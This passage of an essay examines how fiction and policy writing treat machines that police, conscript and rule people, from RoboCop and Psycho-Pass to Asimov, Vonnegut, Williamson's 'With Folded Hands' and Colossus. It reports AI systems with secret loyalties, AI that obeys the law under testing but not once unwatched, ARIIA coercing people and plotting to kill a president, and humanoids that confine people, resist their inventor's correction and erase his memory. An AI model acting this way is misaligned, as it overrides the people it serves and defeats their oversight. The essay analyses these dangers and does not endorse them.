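All the programmers worked with data from the same drive, but the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The results still varied in the group that had the specification, though by less.

Much of the disagreement came from the question of how to count offences, which hardly arises for an officer who measures a car once with a speed gun. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that a programmer with a continuous stream of readings has to decide whether each one is a separate offence or a run of them is one offence, and whether a longer run is worse. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends two minutes at 33 in a 30 zone, one program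 might issue 120 tickets. Another might treat the two minutes as one offence and issue a single ticket, or two if the driver dipped to 30 for a second in the middle. A third might allow a margin of a few miles an hour, as many police officers do, and issue none.

The programmers had no legal training, and a real police force would presumably settle on one specification and check the results, so drivers would meet a narrower range of outcomes than the experiment produced. But somebody would still have to choose between 120 tickets and none. Automation moves the discretion from the officer at the roadside to the programmer, who uses it once, for every driver, without seeing any of them. Sheckley's engineers did the same when they left the word "human" out of their definition. This kind of enforcement still depends on human judgement, but the judgement is made earlier, and the man with the sick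 child in his car cannot reach the person who made it.

### A rule against arresting the boss

After ED-209 fails in *RoboCop*, a rival executive builds a cyborg from the body of Alex Murphy, a policeman murdered by a gang. Reactor's *RoboCop* (2026) quotes the cyborg's three directives that everybody knows about: "Serve the public trust. Protect the innocent. Uphold the law." RoboCop also has a fourth directive, which is marked as classified.

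Murphy discovers what the fourth directive is when he goes to arrest Dick Jones, who employs the leader of that gang. He has good evidence and wants to make the arrest, but his body seizes up. Jones explains that he added the directive himself, and that it shuts the machine down if it tries to arrest a senior officer of OCP. A human policeman might be too frightened or corrupt to arrest a powerful man, but a brave and honest one could still do it. Jones has removed that possibility without telling Murphy or the public.

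A legal technicality frees Murphy to act against Jones. Murphy confronts him in front of the board and plays a recording of his confession, and Jones takes the head of the company hostage. Murphy says that his program does not let him act against an officer of the company. The head of the company shouts that Jones is fired, and Murphy shoots Jones, who falls through a window. The audience tends to cheer, but the directive is still in force. Murphy could stop a criminal executive only because a more senior one fired him, and he still cannot arrest the senior executive.

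The film can also be read as an attack on business. Codell's *Robocop* (1989) calls it a satire on the incongruities of consumer capitalism, and Noë suspects that the corporation is the real target of both the original and the remake. The boardroom scenes support this reading. However, the fear of police who cannot refuse orders explains the fourth directive more exactly. OCP wants a policeman who cannot turn against it, and a dictator or an interior ministry would want the same even without a profit motive.

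### Officers who only seem to decide

An authority that doesn't want to be seen handing its weapons to a machine can have a human hold the gun. The Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012) is set in a future Japan where a network called the Sibyl System scans people's mental states and gives each person a number, the Crime Coefficient. Police officers carry guns called Dominators, which read the number of the person they are aimed at. The trigger locks if the number is below 100. The gun stuns from 100 to 299 and kills from 300 upwards.

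The officer can still choose not to fire. In the first episode, a new inspector, Akane Tsunemori, finds a kidnapped woman whose terror has pushed her number into the lethal range. A colleague takes aim at the woman, and Akane stuns him. She then talks to the woman until the number falls, and another officer stuns the woman instead of killing her. Akane saves her life by using discretion and, in effect, refusing an order.

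Akane cannot fire when the system forbids it. Later in the series a murderer named Makishima, whose number stays low whatever he does, cuts the throat of Akane's friend in front of her while her Dominator stays locked. The Sibyl System has a human in the loop, since someone must pull the trigger, but Akane's judgement counts only when she wants less force than the system would allow. In some ways this resembles a sensible safeguard, like the warrant that police in many countries need before they can search a house. But a lawyer can read a warrant and challenge it in court, whereas neither Akane nor the people she points the gun at can examine Sibyl's reasons.

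The hero of José Padilha's remake of *RoboCop* (2014) has even less control than Akane, and he doesn't know it. American law forbids robot police in the United States, but the company OmniCorp already uses robots to patrol Tehran, where one kills a boy holding a kitchen knife. A senator named after Hubert Dreyfus defends the ban because machines feel nothing. To get round the law, OmniCorp's chief executive, Raymond Sellars, plans to put Alex Murphy, a badly injured policeman, inside a machine so that a man will be making the decisions.

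In tests, however, Murphy is slower than the robots because he hesitates. The company's scientist, Dennett Norton, solves this by letting the software take over in combat and sending signals to Murphy's brain that make him believe the actions are his own. If a court asked Murphy whether he had decided to fire, he would sincerely say yes. OmniCorp has removed the hesitation that the senator's supporters wanted a human being to provide.

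Peterseim (2014), in *Shut the Robo-whining*, saw no compelling reason to remake the film but thought the new version had ideas behind it. Murphy's false decisions are good evidence for that. They also fit an observation by Simon Watson, a robotics lecturer at Manchester. His *Killer robots, free will and the illusion of control* points out that passengers in taxis and planes have already given up control, and that people seem happy to trust an arrangement as long as another human appears to be in charge. Watson takes this as a reason to relax and let machines do their work, while Sellars sees it as a reason to give his product a human face.

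Murphy does recover some control. Noë describes him as leaving the laboratory an unfeeling drone and gradually becoming a person with memories and projects again. At the end he forces himself to shoot Sellars although his programming forbids it. In the 1987 film, Murphy had to wait for someone to dismiss Jones from his job before he could shoot him. The remake is more comforting in this respect, because a man's will defeats a safeguard that engineers have built into him.

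### Coups without soldiers

The argument about refusal also appears outside fiction, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in 2025 with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper starts from the premise that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and they may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, the elite unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament building did not attack, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines did the work of the soldiers and officials, a would-be dictator would no longer need their cooperation.

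Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed in machines the army had bought in good faith. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. The fourth directive in *RoboCop* is a limited secret loyalty, as it protects the company's executives but does not make Murphy fight for them.

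The argument depends on how much of a state's force comes from machines, and no army has yet replaced most of its soldiers. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Brooks (2025) suggests that a narrow focus on relations between soldiers and civilians hides the risks from newer, technological means of coercion that do not involve the military. If she is right, a government might do a good deal of harm without needing soldiers, who could refuse its orders.

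### Machines that refuse

One answer to the fear of a force that cannot refuse orders is to build machines that can. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the user. Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

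An article in Lawfare explains the idea with a hypothetical case from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*. A president orders SEAL Team Six, a unit of naval commandos, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president is immune from prosecution, the commandos have a legal duty to refuse and can go to prison if they don't. The threat of prison would not deter an AI henchman, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

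O'Keefe and colleagues imagine the same order in 2032. A president who is losing an election sends it through an AI adviser to a team of AI agents that specialises in secret cyber operations, so no other human has a chance to refuse. The agents look up her opponent's travel plans, disguise their work as that of foreign hackers, then break into the controls of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan.

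In another of their examples, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight insults a guard. To punish him, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. But the statute does not apply if the warden is an AI agent, because the agent is not a person. Nobody is then liable for the injury, since the state is immune in the example and the pharmacist believed the note.

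Under their remedy, the law would treat AI agents as legal actors, which have duties but need not have rights. In government and other risky settings, it would require developers and users to design agents to obey the law. They compare an agent to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. People would readily require such a knife to do so. Human employees already have no duty to carry out unlawful instructions. The proposal does not cover every law and lets an agent take some legal risks, and they are unsure how far it should extend beyond government.

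O'Keefe and his colleagues have a good reply to Sheckley, and in part to Dreyfus. Older schemes for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate the law into code, and the 52 programmers had trouble doing that for a speed limit. Current language models can read statutes and cases as lawyers do. A modern watchbird would not classify fishing as murder, because it would have read text that shows what people mean by the word.

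However, an AI system that knows the law may not obey it, and the article acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system stays within the limits its designers intend. Hernandez Delgado (2025) worries in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that a system might obey the law during tests and break it once supervision weakens. An inspection of RoboCop's published directives would also have been misleading, because they included "Uphold the law" but a classified directive overruled it. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outsiders to be able to examine AI systems for hidden loyalties.

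A law-following machine would also have to follow bad laws. It would refuse to murder a senator, but in apartheid South Africa it would have arrested black people who could not show a pass, because the pass laws were valid. A human policeman could refuse such an order on grounds of conscience. A government that controlled the legislature could therefore make law-following robots obey many of its orders by passing the right laws first. Requiring robots to follow the law would still make a sudden coup harder, since most coups are illegal.

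### What people do with their freedom

People who prefer machines reply that human officers misuse their freedom. Macintyre tells Gelsen that the best thing about the watchbirds is that they are unemotional and no one can bribe them. In the prison example, the idea of blinding a man for his rudeness comes from the human warden. O'Keefe and his colleagues quote a description of prisons as "sites of astonishing brutality".

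There is good evidence about discretion in traffic stops, which this reading treats as its best example. In Florida the fine for speeding jumps when a driver is ten miles an hour over the limit, and highway patrol officers often write down nine as a kindness. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied the state's ticket records in *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021) and found that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get the lower figure. They estimated that 42 per cent of the officers discriminated. A speed camera would have treated the drivers equally, because it would not have reduced the figure for any of them.

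Human refusal is also less dependable than the coup argument may suggest. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered his roughly five hundred men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to do it. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen accepted. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed at least 1,500 people that day.

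These facts weaken the case for discretion more than the case for refusal. If officers show mercy mostly to people who look like them, a well-written rule without mercy may be fairer. Even rare refusals can be useful, because a plot can fail when a few people in the right positions hold back, as happened in Moscow. A dozen refusals were too few in Józefów, but a machine built for the same task would not have refused at all unless its designers had meant it to.

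Watson goes further and argues that machines are both more reliable and more accountable than people. Greater reliability is plausible for many tasks, but greater accountability is harder to accept. A machine's log may show exactly what it did, which many police reports do not, but the machine cannot be dismissed or sent to prison. Goncalves and Mello could at least trace the leniency and the bias to individual officers, whose superiors could retrain or reassign them.

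## Fear of being used: conscription by machine

Police, human or robot, mostly make people stop doing something, while conscription makes them act for somebody else's purposes. Kuno describes being used this way in "The Machine Stops" when he calls people blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries. Some readers think the deepest fear in all these stories is that a system might treat people as material to sort, shape and use up.

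The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), he described organisations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings. He thought it mattered little that such parts are flesh and blood, because anything used as part of a machine is part of it. His examples were government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations.

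In 1948 a Dominican friar named Dubarle, reviewing an earlier book of Wiener's in *Le Monde*, imagined a governing machine that predicts how whole populations will behave and leaves everyone a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to rule anybody by itself. He was more afraid of the people who would use it to control everyone else, and of politicians whose methods were as indifferent to human beings as a machine's. By his account, a conscript should worry less about whether the recruiter is a machine than about who is using him and for what purpose.

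### Who is chosen, and for what

*Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952), a novel that mentions Wiener in its first chapter, is set in an America where automatic factories have replaced most workers after another world war. Anyone who cannot support himself by doing a job better than a machine works for the government. He can join the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a public works force whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks.

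Test scores determine who has to make this choice. Machines grade young people's examinations and punch the results into a card that stays on file for life. In a bar, a man tells the hero, factory manager Paul Proteus, that his son was one of six hundred who competed for twenty-seven college places and did not get one. The next day he says the boy has hanged himself. Proteus believes the whole story, because the system does this to real boys every year. The man then admits that he never had a son. He is a chaplain who wanted to see how a clever engineer would react.

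The system has almost nothing for these men to do, so it is not obvious that it is using them. About forty members of the Corps stand around on a bridge while one of them fills a hole two feet wide, and the soldiers drill with wooden rifles. Vonnegut said in 1973 that handing decisions to machines was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs, which is a fear of being useless. But a State Department official in the novel mentions that soldiers and Corpsmen spend their wages on what the factories make, so the system needs them as customers.

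It is also hard to say whose purposes they serve. Book Marks' *A 1952 Review of Kurt Vonnegut's First Novel* compares the book with Jack London's *The Iron Heel*, another story of an America under a small ruling class, but points out that Vonnegut's rulers are engineers, not capitalists. Industry in the novel is still privately owned, so Ted Chiang's view that fears of technology are really fears of capitalism partly fits. But the engineers believe in efficiency for its own sake and hardly mention profit.

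Vonnegut's machines also select a man for being ordinary. When a foreign ruler touring the country asks to see an average man's home, the personnel machines eject the card of Edgar Hagstrohm of Chicago, who is average in height, weight, IQ, and number of children and bedrooms. The machines could have estimated that he would die of a heart attack at 76.2, but they could not have inferred that he was having an affair with his best friend's widow. Later, a machine in a police station prints his picture on a wanted notice because he has cut up his house with a blowtorch, gone naked to the widow's door and escaped through a bird sanctuary.

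Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", first published in 1955 and reprinted in *Robot Dreams*, is set in 2008, when a half-mile-long computer called Multivac decides every election in the United States. Multivac holds nearly all the information it needs, but one citizen has to supply the rest. It picks the most representative one, Norman Muller, a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana.

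Muller spends nearly three hours encased in equipment that measures his heartbeat, blood pressure, sweat and brain waves while he answers questions, but he does not vote for anyone. Afterwards he can remember only one question, about the price of eggs. A technician tells him that Multivac will understand his feelings better than he does. Multivac uses his opinions as data, much as a doctor uses a thermometer's reading. Ascher treated the story in 1962 as an extension of the computer forecasts of her day. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* compares Muller to the undecided voter whom American reporters hunt for before every election, although reporters cannot make that voter answer.

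In "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, computers select who must die in a war. The planets Eminiar VII and Vendikar have been fighting for five hundred years. To save their cities, they have replaced bombs with computer-simulated attacks. When a simulated bomb lands, everyone in the area counts as dead and has twenty-four hours to report to a disintegration chamber. The war kills between one and three million people a year on Eminiar. The computers select people only by location, so when a simulated attack hits the starship *Enterprise* in orbit, its visiting crew must report too.

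ARIIA, the Pentagon's AI in the film *Eagle Eye* (2008), chooses people much more precisely. It advises against bombing a man who may not be the terrorist the army is looking for, but the president orders the strike anyway, and it kills civilians. ARIIA concludes that the government has become a danger to the public and plans to kill the president and most of the people in line to succeed him. An Air Force officer locked the plan with his face and voice before he died, so ARIIA needs his identical twin, Jerry Shaw, who works in a copy shop, only for his matching face and voice. It needs Rachel Holloman only because her young son will be playing the trumpet at the Capitol, and his trumpet hides the trigger for a bomb.

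*Eagle Eye* comes closest to showing a machine that uses people for its own plan, which Wiener thought too far-fetched to worry about. Another Asimov story, "The Feeling of Power", fits Wiener's warning better. As Ascher describes it, people have forgotten how to do arithmetic without computers, and one man rediscovers it. The military sees at once that it could replace the computers in missiles with people, who would be lighter and more expendable. The man kills himself when he learns of the plan.

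### Why people obey

In Vonnegut's imagined America, the government makes people obey by threatening to take away what they live on. A council that assigns writers to their work rejects one man's novel because it is twenty-seven pages too long, too hard to read and anti-machine, and orders him to write public relations copy. He refuses, though he will lose his living allowance, housing permit and health cover unless he reports for duty by a set date. The day after the deadline, his wife is trying to sell herself on the streets of Harrisburg because of his refusal, and she says she is proud of him.

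People in this America can appeal, but their appeals have no effect. Bud Calhoun, an engineer, has invented a machine that does his job, putting himself and seventy-one colleagues out of work. Proteus thinks Calhoun is a better designer than the people who do it for a living, but Calhoun's score on an old aptitude test indicates no talent for design. Calhoun writes to his university three times asking it to check the result, and each time he receives another copy of the same graph. Proteus is sorry for him but has no say in whom his own factory employs.

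Private Elmo Hacketts has twenty-three years left of a twenty-five-year term, and on parade he plans what he will say to an officer on the day he gets out. His IQ is on record with the machines and known to everyone, so he will never be promoted unless a machine burns out a tube and misreads his card. Another soldier once altered his card with an icepick to get promoted. The machines confined him to barracks for having had gonorrhoea twenty-six times, then made him a trombonist, though he couldn't whistle a tune. When the foreign ruler asks how the generals get such men to obey if they are not slaves, one general answers, "Patriotism". Hacketts's thoughts contain no patriotism, though he does consider the Army better than the Corps.

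The officials who deal with Muller are polite. A Secret Service agent takes him by armoured car, through streets cleared of traffic, to a hospital where soldiers line the drive. After the questions, Muller says that he will not go through it again, and the smiling technician tells him, "You have no choice, you know. You must." He has to promise in writing never to reveal what happened, and nobody will tell him who has won. Yet he stands to gain a better job and money, and by the end he is proud. In Asimov's last sentence, the citizens exercise their "free, untrammeled franchise" through Muller. The sentence is hard to read without irony, because Muller was not free to leave the room. But Asimov usually wrote kindly of well-programmed computers, so he may not have meant the story as a simple warning.

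On Eminiar, people walk into the chambers because they think they should. Mea 3, a young woman whom the computers have listed as dead, tells Captain Kirk that she wants to live as much as he does, but that if people stop reporting, Vendikar will launch real bombs and far more will die. Her reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Kirk thinks a war this tidy will never end, so he smashes the computers. The scriptwriters let his gamble work, and the two planets begin to talk. A real Mea 3 would have had to weigh the chance of talks against the chance of losing every city on the planet.

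ARIIA recruits people through threats and entrapment, without appealing to duty. It fills Jerry's flat with weapons so that the FBI will take him for a terrorist, then telephones to tell him that he has been "activated". It threatens to derail Rachel's son's train if she disobeys. When another recruit tries to walk away, ARIIA kills him with a falling power line. Rachel still can't shoot Jerry when ARIIA orders her to.

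### A recruiter with a bonus to earn

In Harry Harrison's comic novel *Bill, the Galactic Hero* (1965), Sergeant Grue marches into a farming village behind a twelve-foot robot with thirty arms that plays all the instruments of a band. He earns a bonus for each recruit. Most of the crowd are too old, too young or too fat to recruit, but he notices Bill, a strong young man who is ploughing a field and taking a correspondence course to become a fertiliser operator.

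Grue recruits Bill mostly with machines. One serves Bill a drink full of drugs that weaken his will. Another plays him war films while a beam stimulates the back of his head, and a book shows him his own face above the uniforms of higher and higher ranks, up to grand admiral. A robot tailor strips him and dresses him in red. Bill keeps refusing. Finally, Grue presses a button on his belt, and a coil in the heel of Bill's new boot takes over his nerves and makes his hand sign the form. The coils then march him and the other recruits away in perfect step, and he cannot even turn his head to look at his mother. He is like the man in Aquinas whom others drag along, except that the coil moves Bill by controlling his own legs.

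Sergeant Grue chooses to take Bill, and the machines force him to go. When Bill's widowed mother tells Grue that Bill is her sole support, which would have been grounds for exemption in many real drafts, Grue gives her a coin. A kinder sergeant might have let Bill go. In Vonnegut's America, Proteus is kind, but kindness would not have helped because the outcome depends on the cards.

Grue also has to lie to get a signature, because the Emperor's army pretends that its soldiers are volunteers. Bill can at least feel cheated once the drugs wear off. His splendid uniform turns out to be paper and is in shreds by nightfall. Vonnegut's machines don't have to deceive Hacketts. They give him his true test score, which is harder to resent than a trick. In a television drama that Proteus watches, a boy has learned at the police station that his IQ is 59. His mother consoles him by pointing out that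 clever people are often unhappy, and neither of them asks why the number should decide how he lives.

Four questions bring out how the works differ:

| | Does the person know the reason? | Can they appeal? | Can they refuse? | Do they think the duty legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Player Piano* | Yes, a public test score | Yes, but the same result comes back | Yes, if they can live without income, housing and health cover | Some do; most are resigned to it |
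| "Franchise" | Yes, though not what makes him typical | No | No | Yes, by the end |
| "A Taste of Armageddon" | Yes, a simulated bomb | No | Only by risking force and a real war | Nearly all do |
| *Eagle Eye* | Not until late in the film | No | Yes, at the risk of their own or a child's death | No |
| *Bill, the Galactic Hero* | No, he never hears of the bonus | His mother tries and fails | He does, and a machine overrides him | No |

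No one appeals successfully in any of the five works, including the one with a human recruiter. The last column is more surprising, because the people who give up the most, those of Eminiar, know exactly why the computers have chosen them and accept it. Jerry, Rachel and Bill, who have been told nothing or told lies, resist as well as they can. Five works are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that part of the fear is of agreeing to be used. Muller, for example, is a cog in Wiener's sense and is proud of it.

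### Draft boards, lotteries and a fair machine

One objection is that human authorities also treat people as numbers, and have done it badly. On 1 December 1969 American officials drew 366 capsules from a glass jar, one for each possible birthday, to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. They had filled the container month by month and mixed it poorly, a mistake that a computer choosing at random would have avoided. Stephen Fienberg showed in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971) that dates late in the year tended to come out early. The average January birthday was about 201st in line and the average December birthday about 122nd. The Army called up men with numbers up to 195.

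Local draft boards, which decided who could stay at home, were open to the worse complaint of bias. In 1967 a presidential commission reported in *In Pursuit of Equity* that only 1.3 per cent of their members were black. Board members could also favour the sons of people they knew, like the Florida patrolmen who wrote down a lower speed for some drivers than for others. Anyone who had been through that system might reasonably have preferred a machine.

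The objection is a good answer to the idea that machines introduced the treatment of people as numbers. Wiener would have accepted it, since armies were already on his list. It is less successful against the stories, because none of them is about a lottery among equals, which ignores what people are like. Multivac, ARIIA and Vonnegut's machines all measure people and assign them by their usefulness or lack of it. Both a lottery and this kind of measurement can be called "treating people as numbers", but only the measurement resembles the way a factory grades its materials.

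A fair method of choosing people also does not make the task worth doing. Eminiar has the fairest draft of the five. Nobody can bribe its computers or get a student deferment, and the planet's leader, Anan 7, has lost his own wife to the draft. He believes this fairness justifies the system. It may even help keep the war going, because nobody on Eminiar has a grievance about who gets picked, and such grievances have discredited many real drafts.

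A country can use both a machine and a board. After 1969 the United States used a lottery to set the order of call-up and left local boards to hear claims for exemption. A computer could run such a lottery without changing the hearings, but its fairness would be harder for the public to check. Anybody could watch the capsules come out of the jar on television, whereas only people able to inspect a program can tell whether it is fair. Governments are already automating a more routine part of the process, the list of who is liable, through automatic registration in the United States and an electronic draft register in Russia.

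Machines that draft soldiers seem to be rarer in fiction than machines that arrest people, but the evidence is thin. None of these five works shows a computer running an ordinary military draft. Vonnegut comes nearest, but his recruits can choose the Corps instead. Ascher's survey cannot settle the matter because its headings for computer stories, such as elections, chess and creativity, include none for drafts or arrests.

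If the difference is real, it may be because writers who imagine computers able to run a draft have usually also imagined machines that can fight, which leaves the army little use for conscripts. On a train, Proteus overhears an old sergeant explaining how he won the Silver Star. A lucky shot had knocked out his unit's generator, leaving eighteen men with rifles and bayonets against five hundred of the enemy. One of his corporals turned up with a stolen generator on a truck, and once they plugged it in, the electric fence and automatic guns defeated the attackers.

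## Fear of machine rule: detention for people's own good

Wiener thought in 1950 that a governing machine would be too crude to rule anybody by itself. By 1960 he was less confident, and he warned in an article in *Science* that anyone who starts a machine he cannot then interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one he really wants. Wiener was fond of W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a charm for two hundred pounds and get the money as compensation after factory machinery kills their son.

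Some AI safety researchers see a similar danger in stories about machine rulers. They read the machines literally, as holding power themselves and confining people in pursuit of a badly specified goal, one that omits something its givers cared about. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, catalogue real and fictional failures and list three of these rulers together: the defence computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer VIKI in the film *I, Robot*, and the robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". They class Colossus's takeover as partly negligent, because somebody could have foreseen it, and partly deliberate, though without malice. They think it would have been very hard to prevent, and that the idea of building such a machine was part of the mistake.

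The machine rulers all reason in much the same way. They have orders to keep people safe. Free people sometimes hurt themselves or one another, and confined people can do much less damage. If nothing in their orders outweighs safety, the machines should confine people. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise, which differs from story to story.

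Real authorities accept a little of this reasoning when they use protective detention, but they limit it. Florida kept Kenneth Donaldson in a mental hospital for nearly fifteen years although he was a danger to nobody. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state may not confine a harmless person who can live safely outside, even if he would be more comfortable in the institution. Williamson's robots keep people very comfortable, but they don't recognise any such limit.

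### The humanoids and their list

"With Folded Hands" appeared in the July issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), under a warning that serving mankind was good but protecting it meant destroying it. Silverberg (1968) reprinted it in *Men and Machines*, an anthology of stories about whether machines really serve people. The story's hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds that a rival, the Humanoid Institute, has opened nearby. It offers slim black robots, all controlled by a single great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

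The humanoids take over the town almost without force. Every household gets one on free trial, and people who like it sign over their property in return for complete service. Underhill refuses to sign. Humanoids are soon working at the desks in his bank, which petitions to make him bankrupt. The case goes quickly because all the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants. A few days later the humanoids arrive with eviction orders and a bulldozer.

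A humanoid helping the police also stops Underhill after he drives through a stop light, upset about his business. It politely asks him to drive safely and lets him go, because its function is "not to punish men". It is more lenient than most human officers would be, but it doesn't trust him to drive. It explains that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that once every human being is "completely supervised" there will be no need for police.

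The prohibitions begin at home, and the humanoids give a reason for most of them. Underhill can't open his own bathroom door because their service includes every task. He can't work the taps in case he drowns himself. His young son Frank loses his football, skates and pocketknife. When Underhill sarcastically suggests wooden building blocks, a humanoid answers that wood is dangerously hard and may splinter. His wife, Aurora, may no longer cook, sew or drive. She turns to novels, but the humanoids take them away because the stories are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Then they take her sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life. When Frank runs away, a humanoid recognises him on the road and brings him back to school, which is the closest the story comes to an ordinary arrest.

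Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, has seen a planet where the service is complete, and he calls its inhabitants "pampered prisoners". The humanoids there have banned science and most active sports. They ration alcohol, supervise sex, and keep anything a person could use for suicide out of reach.

Most of the humanoids' reasons are true, since knives do cut and people do fall out of windows. Their false premise is that any reduction in danger justifies any loss of freedom. Keeping wooden blocks off the list would require judging that a child's game is worth the risk of a splinter, but the directive gives the game no weight.

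A better list would not have helped Underhill's daughter, Gay, who wants to be a great musician. The humanoids let her play the violin and give her excellent lessons, but she stops playing because she will never be as good as they are. Like the other people of Two Rivers, she loses much of her freedom, and she also loses her reason for using what is left.

### What happens to the unhappy

Scott and Yampolskiy imagine a superintelligence that keeps humans in boot camps, physically fit and as miserable as possible. The humanoids interpret their directive as covering happiness as well as safety, so they would notice this misery, but they would treat it by changing the person.

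Sledge learned this from a stranger who came to kill him. The man had crossed volcanic mountains on foot to reach the humanoids' headquarters, and Sledge had never seen such hatred in anyone's eyes. The humanoids took him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he was in bed with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy. The humanoids told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis.

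In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly suggests that an AI told to make people happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. He calls this perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate. The humanoids' brain operations depend on the premise that happiness is good however it comes about. Underhill rejects that premise when he tells a humanoid that too much care can smother people without making them happy.

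The humanoid understands Underhill's objection but treats it as a symptom, so understanding him better would not help him. When it asks why he opposed it, he explains himself clearly, and it replies that others have protested "only at first". Sheckley's watchbirds, by contrast, could not tell fishing from murder, and a machine with a better grasp of language would not have made their mistakes.

Sledge turns out to be the inventor of the humanoids. He had exempted himself from their control, so they could not touch him or limit his freedom unless he asked. He had also built their central brain to protect the directive against human interference. When he tried to rewrite the directive to let people take risks, the two safeguards conflicted. The humanoids decided that he was now as dangerous as any other man, ignored the exemption, and put him on a ship.

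In Underhill's garage apartment, Sledge builds a weapon meant to destroy Wing IV from more than a hundred light-years away. The humanoids have known about it from the start, but they let him finish because they want its power source, and then disable the weapon. When Sledge collapses, the robot beside him does nothing, because the directive is no longer in danger and his exemption again prevents the robot from helping him. He has to give up the exemption to get treatment.

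The next day he is pink and cheerful, with a bandaged head. A humanoid says it has removed a tumour that made him believe he had invented the humanoids. He no longer remembers inventing them, and he was the one person who might have been able to reverse their decisions. On the drive home a humanoid asks Underhill whether he is unwell. Underhill insists he is perfectly happy and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

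### Williamson's crib

Williamson later gave two explanations of the story's origin. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), he connected it with the end of the Second World War and the atomic bomb. He had felt that things people had "developed with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run". Sledge's history follows that pattern closely. As a young man he published a few pages of difficult mathematics about the forces inside atoms, which military authorities cleared because nobody could see a use for it. Within about two years, weapons based on it had wrecked his planet, and he built the humanoids to make amends.

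Williamson thought of the other explanation only much later. He had spent his first years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, in Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it too long. He could not hate her for it, because he loved her, but he thought the experience had left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection. Her reasons were as good as most of the humanoids', since there were scorpions on the floor, but a child outgrows a crib, unlike the humanoids' protection.

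Neither explanation makes the story an attack on machines in general. Williamson told McCaffery that it was "wrongheaded" to imagine a society without technology. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov's kindly robots rather than a return to the hostile ones of earlier fiction. Under Asimov's three laws, robots must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and must protect themselves if neither of the other laws forbids it. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* argues that Williamson's short directive makes much the same points. Asimov's laws set clearer priorities, but they also rank obedience below preventing harm, so a robot that applied them as thoroughly as the humanoids apply their directive could also have taken away Aurora's needles.

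Williamson gave some support to readers who think the machines stand for something else. In 1983, in an interview with Tibbetts in *Wonder's Child*, he called the humanoids "a sort of metaphor for society", which he thought limited people's freedom more and more as technology drove it. Institutions can reason as the humanoids do. A mild example is a school that forbids running in the playground because children fall over. But parents can complain and the head teacher can change the rule, while the humanoids have made both impossible. In this respect, the story is more about a certain kind of machine than about the society of 1947.

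### Colossus and the prevention of war

The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) threatens people far more openly. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) describes Joseph Sargent's 1970 film as a faithful adaptation of the book. The United States buries a computer in the Rocky Mountains and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles, so that no emotional or muddled person can start a war. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has made sure that no enemy can break in and switch it off, which means that Americans cannot do so either.

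Colossus soon announces that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange information. When the alarmed governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it.

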